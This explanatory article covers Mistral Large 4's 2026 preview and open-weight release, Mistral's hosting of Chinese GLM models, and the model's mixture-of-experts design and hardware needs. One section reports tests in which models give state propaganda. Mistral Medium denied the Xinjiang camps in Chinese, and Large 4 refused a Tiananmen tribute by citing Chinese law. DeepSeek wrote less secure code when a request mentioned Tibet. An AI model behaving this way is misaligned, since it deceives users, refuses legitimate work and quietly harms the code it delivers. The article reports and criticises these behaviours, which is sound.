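# Mistral Large 4 ("le Chonk"): the October 2026 preview and open-weight release

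## What Mistral released in October 2026

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer text. The French company Mistral AI built it with about one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. It accepts images and text but answers only in text. Mistral opened a public preview on October 6, 2026, and on October 29 it announced the release of the weights, the files that let other people run the model themselves. The company also calls the model ML4 or "le Chonk".

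On October 6, Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the provider's servers. Customers could not yet download the weights, which Mistral described as "coming soon" in its changelog for that day. It also set the price at half the normal rate for two weeks. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were to test the same model with lighter moderation (the provider's filtering of requests or answers) and more of its computer security abilities switched on, while everyone else could use the moderated version.

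Mistral's announcement gave the release date for the weights only as "the end of the month". *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) and *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026), both published the same day as the announcement, gave the date as October 27. Mistral also promised details of the architecture, more test results and an account of the later stages of training, which were still under way. The company was training Large 4 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

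After customers tried the preview at the start of October, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning before publishing the weights at the end of the month. Some scores changed considerably. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mistral lists 28% for the preview and 41% for the October 29 version. A score for "Mistral Large 4" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

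### From a June joke to the October weights

- May 2026: Mistral renames its assistant, Le Chat, as Vibe.
- June 13–14: A fictional Mistral model, "Le Chaton Fat", spreads from Reddit to X.
- June 17: The French technology site Numerama reports that chief executive Arthur Mensch has announced a real open-weight model for the summer, with early access in July.
- September 8: Mistral announces €3 billion of new funding.
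- October 6: The public preview of Large 4 opens.
- October 27: The date that the press had given for the weights passes without them.
- October 29: Mistral releases the weights of the further-trained version.

Two sources besides Mistral's own announcement support the last date, October 29. Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish and download models, welcomed Large 4 that day in merve's post *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026), and *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the same date.

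### The company

Mistral AI is a Paris company that Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix started in April 2023. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists them as chief executive, chief science officer and chief technology officer. The company sells models, computing capacity and software to large organisations, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. In May 2026 it had 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion of revenue that year, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. That was a steep target, since in February Sharecast News (2026) had put its annualised revenue, projected from recent sales, at just over $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round in September, at a valuation of more than €21 billion including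 the new money. The South Korean manufacturer Samsung Electronics led the round, with the private equity firm PSG and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, as co-leads. A year earlier, a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had valued the company at €11.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). Mistral announced the September round only four weeks before the preview, so the money probably paid for little of Large 4.

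### Parameters, tokens and weights

Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Its predecessor, Large 3, has 675 billion. A formula for the price of a flat might have just two parameters, one multiplied by the floor area and one added to the result. Training that formula means adjusting both numbers until its prices come close to those of flats already sold, and Large 4 works on the same principle. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text, because of a design called a mixture of experts, but a computer that runs it still has to store them all. At one byte per parameter, that takes about a thousand gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of working memory.

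These pieces of text are called tokens, and each is often a short word or part of a longer one. A model might handle "unmoderated" as "un", "moder" and "ated". Providers set their models' limits and prices in tokens. Large 4 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels. In November, Maier gave its API price as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. At those rates, a customer who sends in a 100,000-token report and gets back a 10,000-token analysis pays about nine cents.

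Between October 6 and October 29, the public could use Large 4 only through an API and could not download its weights. A bank that uses an API to search its loan contracts needs no special hardware and can start the same afternoon, but it has to send the contracts to the provider's servers. The provider also chooses the model version, sets the price, decides which requests to filter, and can close the service. If the bank downloads the weights instead, it can run the model in its own building without an internet connection, and nobody can take the copy back or quietly change it. But the bank then needs staff to keep the model running and has to buy or rent the hardware, which for a trillion parameters means a server with several specialised chips.

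Downloading the weights also changes which safeguards apply. Mistral's moderation filters run on its servers, outside the model, so a bank that runs the weights itself does not get them. The bank does get whatever refusals Mistral trained into the model, because the training that makes a model decline requests is stored in its parameters. Those refusals remain at least until someone retrains the model.

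An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, whatever the licence allows them to do with it. Many writers call such models "open source", and the two terms are easy to confuse. Ostrovsky (2026), in the *TIME* profile *Mistral*, describes open-source AI as models that anyone can download, modify and run. Deutscher (2026) used the term in the headline *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* on October 6, before the public could download anything. Mistral itself switches between the two terms in its announcement of the preview.

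In software, "open source" has a narrower meaning. The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, including commerce. For AI, stricter definitions also require the training code and a description of the training data, since nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so a start-up can build it into a paid product and owe Mistral nothing. The same start-up should read the terms before using Large 4, because Franzen reported on the day of the preview that Mistral planned a licence of its own. "Open-weight" is the safer term for Large 4 because it means that people can download the weights, without implying that they may use them for any purpose.

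### Why "le Chonk"

Mistral's assistant used to be called Le Chat, French for "the cat" and a pun on online chat. In May 2026, at the company's first summit in Paris, Mensch announced that it would be renamed Vibe. Some Reddit users were sorry to lose the cat. According to the blog post *Le Chaton Fat, the model too fat to be true* (2026), which draws on reports in Numerama and *Business Insider*, they began inventing successors, including "Le Chaton Fat" (*chaton* is French for "kitten").

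The joke reached X on a Saturday and became one of the most discussed subjects there within hours. By Monday, Lellouche (2026) had explained to Numerama's readers in *Le Chaton Fat* that this French model, supposedly better than Anthropic's Claude Mythos, did not exist.

The fake specifications were funny partly because they looked so much like real ones. They described a mixture of experts with 30 trillion parameters and a limit of one million tokens. They also listed a score of 90.6 on MMLU-Pro, an established test of knowledge and reasoning, just ahead of the 88.9 listed for a real model, Claude Fable 5. Further down, they listed a speed of "1,000 meows per second" and included "maximum chonk" among the features. One parody website claimed that the model had 24 trillion parameters, ran at zero tokens per second and was available only to French citizens. Fake press releases claimed that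 the European Union had suspended the model because it was "too heavy to regulate".

*Le Chaton Fat, the model too fat to be true* treats the joke as half satire of launches that rest on a chart of test scores, and half wish for a European model that could compete with the American and Chinese ones. The second part seems right, since people in the industry joined in so readily. Ethan Mollick, co-director of a generative AI lab at the Wharton business school, expected questions about the "ginormous cat model" in meetings. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm holds a stake in Mistral, helped spread the jokes. Mensch posted the correction "It's actually le gros chaton" (the big kitten). Maier recounts that a cartoon cat then appeared on the website of Mistral's coding tool.

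Mensch also used the attention to publicize the company's plans. Within days of the joke, he set them out in a series of posts and announced the open-weight model for the summer, as Baba Aissa reported in *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (2026). By July the technology press was writing about a large Mistral model as forthcoming, but it did not reach the public until October.

"Chonk" is internet slang for a very fat cat, and the word had already appeared in the fake specifications. Mistral introduced the model in its preview announcement as "Unofficially ML4, very officially: le Chonk". Company executives told Franzen that the name was a deliberate nod to the people who had been hoping for a huge Mistral model. When asked whether Large 4 was in effect the model from the joke, Lample called it a first version of the idea and said that larger ones would follow. Large 4 has about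 a thirtieth of the parameters listed in the fans' fake specifications, but the same limit of one million tokens.

### Mistral's claims for the model

Mistral claimed that the preview was competitive with the strongest open models, performed well above any open-weight model from the United States or Europe, and was the best open model in cybersecurity, finance and law. It claimed that the October 29 version ranked first among open-weight models in coding. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres and presents it as a foundation for "sovereign AI", its term for AI in which the customer or country controls the models, location and operation.

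## Mistral's hosting of Chinese GLM models before and after Large 4

Mistral, which promotes sovereign AI, was already selling access to a Chinese model when the Large 4 preview opened in October. On August 11, 2026, eight weeks before the preview, the company announced that its platform would run other laboratories' open-weight models. The first was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Mistral has offered GLM models ever since, and on December 2 it added the newest, GLM-5.4.

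### Mistral's models before Large 4

Mistral's best open model at the start of 2026 was Large 3, released on December 2, 2025. Mistral reported at the time that Large 3 had entered LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, in sixth place among open models. It came second among open models that do not "reason" (write out long working before they answer), so four of the five open models above it were reasoning models. Mistral promised a reasoning version of Large 3.

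In late 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* named Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and three other Chinese models as the four best open models, with Mistral "not too far behind". GLM-4.6 ranked only 19th on LMArena when closed models were included, about 65 points below the leaders. With a gap of that size, voters still prefer the weaker model in about two out of five comparisons. Mistral was thus fairly close to the Chinese laboratories, at least on the questions that LMArena's visitors ask.

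Mistral did worse on harder tasks the following spring. It released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, two months after Z.ai released GLM-5. On May 20, LLM Stats' *GLM-5 vs Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) had results for both models on only two tests, and GLM-5 led on both. The tests were SWE-Bench Verified, which involves fixing bugs in real software, and BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts on the web. Two tests are weak evidence of a general lead. But GLM-5 was also much cheaper, at $3.20 per million output tokens against $7.50 for Medium 3.5, so a customer who wanted a coding model had little reason to pick Mistral's.

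### GLM-5.2 and the August announcement

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is publicly traded. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It released GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* puts the model at 753 billion parameters, with about 40 billion active per token. GLM-5.2 is about three-quarters the size of Large 4 and also accepts a million tokens at once, but it handles only text. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying Z.ai, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

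Coding was its strength. The news digest *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* lists launch scores of 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of work on real software projects, and 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Le Recul gives 58.6 on SWE-bench Pro for GPT-5.5, the closed model that OpenAI had released in April, and puts the cost of GLM-5.2 at about a sixth of GPT-5.5's for coding work of this kind. (The 81.0 is not comparable with Large 4's 28% and 41%, which come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the test.)

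Developers also liked GLM-5.2. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) quotes Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who had used it all day and called it the first open model good enough for daily work. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) was nearly as positive, although the model drew a worse opossum on a scooter than its predecessor had.

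The release was also well timed. Shen recounts that Anthropic had shelved Claude Fable 5 the day before to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign users. European companies had just seen how quickly the US government could cut off their access to an American model when a strong Chinese model became available to download.

Two months later, Mistral offered to run it for them. Until then, its platform had served only its own models, as Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first* points out. Mistral announced the change in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, which also covered a choice of server region and a plan to pool customers' long-term commitments to buy computing capacity. Third-party models would run on the same infrastructure as Mistral's own, with the same regional controls and service commitments.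 Mistral argued that customers no longer build on a single model and that sovereignty includes the freedom to choose between several.

Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technical chief, gave a blunter reason. Le Recul quotes him in French as saying that GLM-5.2 was excellent, everyone loved it and it was open-weight, so there was no good reason to go without it. The scores support him on coding. His answer also amounts to an admission that Mistral had no equally good coding model of its own, since having one would have reduced its need to host GLM-5.2.

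Mistral could charge for GLM-5.2, which anyone could download for free, because running a model of this size is expensive. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* estimates that GLM-5, which is almost as large, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Companies also have to vet every new supplier. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, describes a customer that uses Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex coding, without needing a separate cloud provider, technical integration and compliance procedure for each. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling access to many companies' models in this way, and Amazon's range included Mistral's.

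### What happens to a customer's data

Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 and published its weights. Mistral runs a copy on its own servers "without Mistral modifications" (Mistral, *Z.ai GLM 5.2*, 2026). If a French insurer uses Mistral's API to find a bug in its claims software and chooses the European region, Mistral's servers there run the model on the code and return the answer. Z.ai sees neither the code nor the answer, and cannot tell that the insurer made a request. If the insurer used Z.ai's own API instead, the code would go to Z.ai.

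The weights cannot bypass this arrangement on their own, because only the software that loads them can connect to the internet, and Mistral chooses and runs that software.

Mistral promises to keep processing in the chosen region, except for limited transfers to sub-processors (companies that handle data on its behalf), some of which may leave the region. This exception applies to Mistral's entire regional service, so an insurer that accepts it for Large 4 takes on no extra transfer risk by using GLM.

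The MIT licence requires no payment to Z.ai, so any fee would have to come from a separate agreement. But Z.ai certainly gains reach. Le Recul describes the free release of China's best models as a strategy for occupying the market rather than as generosity, and a well-known European company helps that strategy by recommending one of them to its customers.

### The Entity List and the question of sovereignty

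Le Recul reports that Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. The US Department of Commerce uses this list for foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation any American goods, software or technology that the export rules cover.

Mistral, which markets itself on European sovereignty, was therefore serving a model from a blacklisted Chinese supplier. Le Recul considers the decision rational and probably right commercially, but objects that it changes what "sovereign" means in European companies' contracts. The word once suggested a European model on European servers, but for GLM-5.2 it can refer only to the servers.

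The blacklisting is the weaker part of the objection. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to Z.ai, and Mistral supplies nothing to Z.ai by running model files that Z.ai has already given away. The list does not forbid a French company from using them.

Political pressure is also a concern. Four days after Mistral's announcement, Washington said it would ask its partners to choose a side, according to Le Recul. Two House committees had already questioned Airbnb in April about its use of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer service, and they questioned DoorDash in July, according to *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026). A European company with a large American business could reasonably worry about facing similar questions.

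The open model offers better continuity of supply. Mistral's copy of the weights would keep working even if Z.ai closed or Beijing barred it from dealing with Europe. The foreign users who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June had no such copy. Someone who mainly fears a sudden loss of access has good reason to prefer downloaded Chinese weights to an American API, although Mistral's own open weights would serve just as well.

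### What local hosting does not settle

Mendès France accepts that the data stays in Europe but still calls these models small Trojan horses for Chinese propaganda, arguing that hosting a model in Paris does not change what it learned in training.

To test this, Mendès France collected 4,409 answers from several models between October 23 and 31, 2026. The questions covered subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as the Tiananmen massacre, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. GLM, which Mendès France reached through Mistral's API, gave propaganda or refused to answer in 64% of cases in Chinese and 47% in English. The article does not specify the version of GLM, but it was probably GLM-5.3, which Mistral was recommending by then.

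These percentages come from questions chosen to provoke the problem. The result may never matter to an insurer fixing a bug in its claims software, since it will seldom ask about Tibet. It matters a great deal to a newspaper, school or ministry that builds a public chatbot on GLM, and the English figure shows that avoiding Chinese is not enough to prevent the problem. Mendès France also found that none of the European hosts examined for the article warned their customers.

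The same influence can also affect code, where it is less obvious. Mendès France cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote insecure code in 27% of cases when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% when it did not. GLM may behave differently, but a customer could miss this kind of fault because a programmer reviewing the code has no reason to connect a security hole with a place name in the request.

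Coding agents run commands on the customer's machines, and some of those commands can reach the internet. Open weights do not send data back by themselves, but an agent's safety also depends on what the surrounding software allows it to do. A careful customer would restrict an agent's network access whichever country its model came from.

It would be convenient for Mistral if the political problem were confined to its Chinese guest, but the same tests caught its own models. When Mendès France asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, it denied that they existed in 69 answers out of 70. It never did so in 10 answers in French and English. Large 4 refused, in Chinese, to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes cited Chinese law. (The testing began on the preview and ended after the October 29 release, so the refusals could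 belong to either version.)

Every large model trains on Chinese-language text, much of it written under censorship, which may partly explain why a French model would cite Chinese law. It cannot be the whole explanation, because American models presumably trained on similar text and denied the camps in only 2 of 138 answers. Mendès France's results for Amália, a model funded by the Portuguese state, suggest another possible cause. Amália's developers used DeepSeek to generate part of its safety training data and a tool from Alibaba to filter it. Amália then answered "no" to questions about the camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the 1989 shootings 26 times out of 36. EuroLLM, the European model they built it from, never answered "no" to these questions. Whether anything similar happened at Mistral is unknown, and the company did not reply to Mendès France's questions.

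So a model released under a European name may still follow the Chinese government's line, and hosting a model in a European data centre certainly does not prevent this. Because GLM's weights are open, Mistral or a customer could test it on these subjects and retrain it, which nobody outside the laboratory can do with a closed model. In its August announcement, Mistral listed the ability to inspect and adapt a model among the advantages of open weights, but it then served GLM-5.2 unmodified.

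### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.4

Three days after Mistral announced GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis describes GLM-5.3 as the same base model with further training, and Z.ai advertised it for coding and new computer security abilities. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports launch scores from both outside and internal testing. An outside company, Proximal, ran the coding test FrontierSWE, while Z.ai ran PostTrainBench and averaged three attempts.

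Mistral deprecated GLM-5.2 on September 29 and told customers to use GLM-5.3 for new work. GLM-5.2 had been the recommended version for seven weeks. Any company that had spent those weeks checking GLM-5.2's answers had to repeat the checks on GLM-5.3 or build on a version Mistral no longer recommended.

Mistral made the switch one week before the Large 4 preview, while it was preparing its own flagship. On December 2, five weeks after announcing the Large 4 weights, it began offering GLM-5.4 on the day of the model's release, which it called "day zero". It described GLM-5.4 as another option for coding and long agentic tasks "alongside" Large 4. Hosting a model with a new design on its release day suggests that Z.ai gave Mistral some advance notice, which would make their relationship closer than if Mistral only downloaded public files.

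GLM-5.4 is a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers once. *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (Willison, 2026) quotes Z.ai's explanation that in a looped model one group of layers runs several times, and each pass refines the result of the one before. In GLM-5.4, 28 layers of the GLM-5 base model run twice. The second pass uses the same parameters as the first, so the model does more computation on each token but needs no more storage. Mistral's product page lists 750 billion "active" parameters, but this is almost certainly the total, because it closely matches the 753 billion that GLM-5.2 stores and Mistral writes that the model has stayed the same size. Unlike GLM-5.2, GLM-5.4 can also read images, such as screenshots.

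Mistral charges about twice as much for GLM-5.4 as for its own Large 4. GLM-5.4 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same as GLM-5.3. The report analysis that costs nine cents with Large 4 would cost about 18 cents with GLM-5.4. Mistral evidently expects some customers to find the Chinese model worth the extra cost.

Those customers depend on Z.ai for the next GLM model, which may be late. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on November 26 that new American rules were limiting Chinese laboratories' access to data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic were also making it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing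 Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) warned that it might not appear until 2027. Mistral can keep serving GLM-5.4 in the meantime, whatever the US government decides.

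## How the model is built

Like the GLM models that Mistral hosts, Large 4 is a mixture of experts. Mistral lists 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Some sites give 52 billion active parameters because they also count the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into tokens. A vision encoder with 1.6 billion parameters converts images into the same kind of numbers as text. The million-token limit is exactly 1,048,576 tokens. These figures apply to both the preview and the October 29 version, since further training changes the parameters' values, not their number.

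### One token's path through the model

Suppose one token in a request is the word "contract". The model looks it up in a table to get its vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. First, the attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector reflects whether the text is about a lease or a disease. Then a few small neural networks, called experts, process the vector without using other tokens' vectors. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token using those probabilities.

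After the attention step, Large 4 has 128 separate networks, called experts, plus a shared one. Each token goes through the shared expert and only 4 of the 128, according to Maier. In a conventional model, this step is one large network, and every token passes through all of it.

A small component called the router determines which four experts run for each token. It holds one list of numbers for each expert and combines the token's vector with each list to get 128 scores. The model runs the four experts with the highest scores and skips the other 124, which saves most of the computation. The shared expert runs for every token. It can learn what nearly all tokens need, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

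The layer then adds up the five outputs:

y = S(x) + w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x) + w₃E₃(x) + w₄E₄(x)

Here x is the token's vector, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₄ are the four selected experts, and w₁ to w₄ are weights that favour the experts with higher scores. Models differ in how they compute the weights. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with a similar layout, divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the selected scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0 and the weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Each expert returns a whole vector, but the arithmetic is the same at every position, so this example with invented numbers follows just one:

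| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 17 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9 |
| No. 42 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.3 |
| No. 88 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.6 |
| No. 103 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Shared | none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 2.0 |

The layer adds this 2.0 to the number already at that position and passes the vector on. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so the token's four experts in the next layer are unrelated to No. 17 and No. 42. A router can pick 4 experts from 128 in about 10.7 million ways.

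Developers don't assign the experts subjects such as law or medicine, despite the name. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and the resulting division of labour need not match any subject a person would recognise. Developers also have to keep the load fairly even, because if the router sent most tokens to the same few experts, the rest would take up memory but rarely be used.

### Where the parameters are

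The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many parameters belong to the experts. Let E be the size of one expert, summed over all the layers, and let R be everything that runs for every token, such as attention, the shared expert and the embedding and output layers. The model stores 128 experts and a token uses four of them, so:

128E + R ≈ 1,050 billion

4E + R ≈ 52 billion

Subtracting one line from the other gives 124E ≈ 998 billion. Each expert therefore has about 8 billion parameters, and everything else has about 20 billion. By this estimate, the 128 experts contain about 98% of the model's parameters.

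These figures are not Mistral's and rest on rounded totals. But the same method works well on Large 3, whose dimensions are known. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, from which the method gives 5.11 billion per expert. The reference site ApX lists vectors of 7,168 numbers and experts with an inner width of 4,096. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 4,096 numbers, or about 88 million parameters per layer. Large 3 has 61 layers. If 58 of them contain experts, as in DeepSeek V3, the total per expert is again 5.11 billion.

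Mistral seems to have made Large 4 bigger almost entirely by enlarging its experts. It has as many experts as Large 3, but each is more than 50% larger, while the rest of the model has stayed at around 20 billion parameters.

### A context of a million tokens

Long inputs take a lot of memory because of attention. For each token it processes, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which attention uses to process later tokens. Large 3's attention has 128 parallel parts, called heads, and each needs 128 numbers for its key and 128 for its value, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. For a million tokens and 61 layers, a server would need about 2.1 terabytes at one byte per number, twice the memory needed for all of Large 4's parameters.

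In 2024, DeepSeek introduced a remedy called multi-head latent attention. The model stores one compressed list of numbers for each token and computes the keys and values from it when needed. ApX reports that this list has 512 numbers in Large 3, a sixty-fourth of the full set. This shrinks the 2.1 terabytes to about 33 gigabytes, plus a little extra to record the tokens' positions.

Large 4 probably uses this attention design, though Mistral's specification does not name the one it uses. Mistral used it in Small 4, a March 2026 model that also uses 4 of 128 experts. Unsloth's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* gives setup instructions that start that model with attention software written for the compressed format. Large 4 can take in four times as many tokens as Small 4, whose limit is about 256,000, so it needs the compression even more.

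Compression saves memory, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. With Large 3's dimensions, a token at the end of a million-token input would take about 4 trillion operations for attention alone, some 40 times as many as Large 4 needs for all its active parameters. DeepSeek later added sparse attention, in which a quick first pass selects a limited number of earlier tokens and the full comparison covers only those. Large 4 may have a similar shortcut, but Mistral's specification does not list one. A customer who plans to send in whole archives should therefore test the speed at full length first.

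### What it takes to run

A model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Large 4 therefore needs about 98 billion operations per token, not counting the comparisons in attention. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need 2.1 trillion, about 21 times as many.

The mixture of experts saves no memory, because the next token may need any expert in any layer, and loading experts from disk on demand would be too slow. Four experts take up about 32 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a fast drive reading 10 gigabytes a second would take about three seconds to load them for a single token.

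At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) recommends a server with eight GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and more than a terabyte of GPU memory. Eight Nvidia H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, hold 640 gigabytes, too little for the weights. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for keys and values. Eight of the newer B200s hold over 1,400 gigabytes, enough for the weights and many long conversations. Such servers typically cost several hundred thousand dollars.

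Large 4 is too big for a single desktop machine built for AI developers. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) describes linking two of its DGX Station workstations to run GLM-5.3, because the largest models no longer fit on one. Large 4 is about 40% bigger than GLM-5.3 and would probably need a third workstation, even when compressed.

A provider with many customers uses the same hardware much more efficiently because it processes tokens from many requests together, and different tokens use different experts. With even routing, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer, whereas a single token uses 3%. A company with only a few users pays for the same memory and leaves most of it idle. For a first prototype, CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) recommends Mistral's API.

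### Quantized versions

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so the software rounds each parameter to one of the available values. To reduce the rounding error, it divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scale for each block, so a block of tiny numbers can use all 16 values within its own narrow range.

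Mistral published a 4-bit version of the October 29 weights in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, according to CodeReport Global. It runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 parameters, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per parameter and the whole model to about 590 gigabytes. Four B200s could hold that with some memory left over.

The company Unsloth, which had access to the weights before their release, made smaller versions for llama.cpp, a program that can split a model between GPU memory and a computer's ordinary memory. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* measures how often each one ranks the same next token first as the original does:

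| Unsloth's version | File size | Average bits per parameter | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit, smallest | 233 GB | 1.8 | 90.6% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 2.9 | 95.6% |
| 3-bit | 493 GB | 3.8 | 96.6% |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.6 | 97.8% |
| 5-bit | 784 GB | 6.0 | 98.5% |
| 6-bit | 890 GB | 6.8 | 98.6% |

The averages, worked out from the file sizes, are higher than the names suggest because Unsloth keeps the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Four bits looks like the best compromise for anyone with enough memory, since moving to six bits adds 285 gigabytes and gains less than one percentage point.

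Only the 1-bit version fits in 256 gigabytes of memory, which is available on a well-equipped Mac Studio or two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers combined. The 2-bit version needs 310 to 390 gigabytes according to Unsloth, and about 512 gigabytes on an Apple computer according to CodeReport Global. The two figures are compatible, since the next size up from 256 gigabytes may be 512.

Unsloth's "top-1 accuracy" measures how often a compressed version's first choice of token matches the original's, not how often it answers questions correctly. The 1-bit version scores 91%, so its first choice differs for about one token in eleven. Many of these differences will be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big", but a wrong variable name can break a program, and a long coding task has thousands of chances for such a mistake. Test scores for the October 29 version therefore don't carry over to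 a heavily compressed copy.

Mistral released Large 3 with a 4-bit version that ran on one server with eight H100s or eight of the older A100s. Large 4's 4-bit weights would nearly fill the same server's memory, so a company that already runs Large 3 may need new hardware to upgrade.

### Large 3 and the design of DeepSeek V3

When Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, outside researchers found that its configuration closely matched that of DeepSeek V3, published a year earlier. Both models have 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, 128 attention heads and a compressed list of 512 numbers per token.

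| | DeepSeek V3 | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 675 billion | 1,050 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 41 billion | 49 billion |
| Experts per layer, without the shared one | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Vision encoder | none | 2.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Maximum context, in tokens | 128,000 | 256,000 | 1 million |

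DeepSeek V3 and Large 3 differ mainly in their experts. Large 3 has half as many, each twice as wide, and selects half as many per token, so the amount of expert computation is the same. The models' total parameter counts are closer than they look. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the figures for Large 3 include its vision encoder, and the language model alone has 673 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active.

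The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, so Mistral almost certainly started from DeepSeek's design. That does not mean it copied DeepSeek's model. An architecture sets how many layers and experts a model has and how they connect, but the model's knowledge is in its parameter values, and Mistral reports that it trained Large 3 from scratch. The architecture also cannot explain why Mistral's models sometimes repeat Chinese government positions, because a model picks those up in training.

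Adopting a published design is ordinary practice. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had collected diagrams and fact sheets for 102 models by September 2026, along with a tool for comparing any two. Ideas have also moved in the other direction. Mistral helped to popularise open mixtures of experts in 2023 with Mixtral, which had eight experts per layer and selected two, a year before DeepSeek V3 appeared. A company that reuses a proven design needs fewer experiments and can use software that other developers have already tuned for it. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a published idea, so Mistral does not depend on DeepSeek for supplies or permission. However, the match between Large 3 and DeepSeek's design undercuts any suggestion that Mistral designed Large 3 independently of Chinese research.

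Large 4 keeps at least part of the DeepSeek V3 layout but no longer matches it closely. It has the same arrangement of experts as Large 3 and probably the same type of attention. Its dimensions must differ from Large 3's, because its experts together are more than 50% larger. Mistral must have added layers, widened the experts or lengthened the vectors.

### Low, medium and high reasoning

Large 4 is a reasoning model, and the October 29 version has three settings for how much reasoning it writes out. Mistral recommends low for simple tasks, medium for everyday ones, and high, which is the default, for the hardest.

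All three settings use the same weights and need the same server. They differ in how many tokens the model writes, and each token takes 98 billion operations. A 200-token answer without any working takes about 20 trillion operations. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of working, the same answer takes about 510 trillion, and the customer waits much longer.

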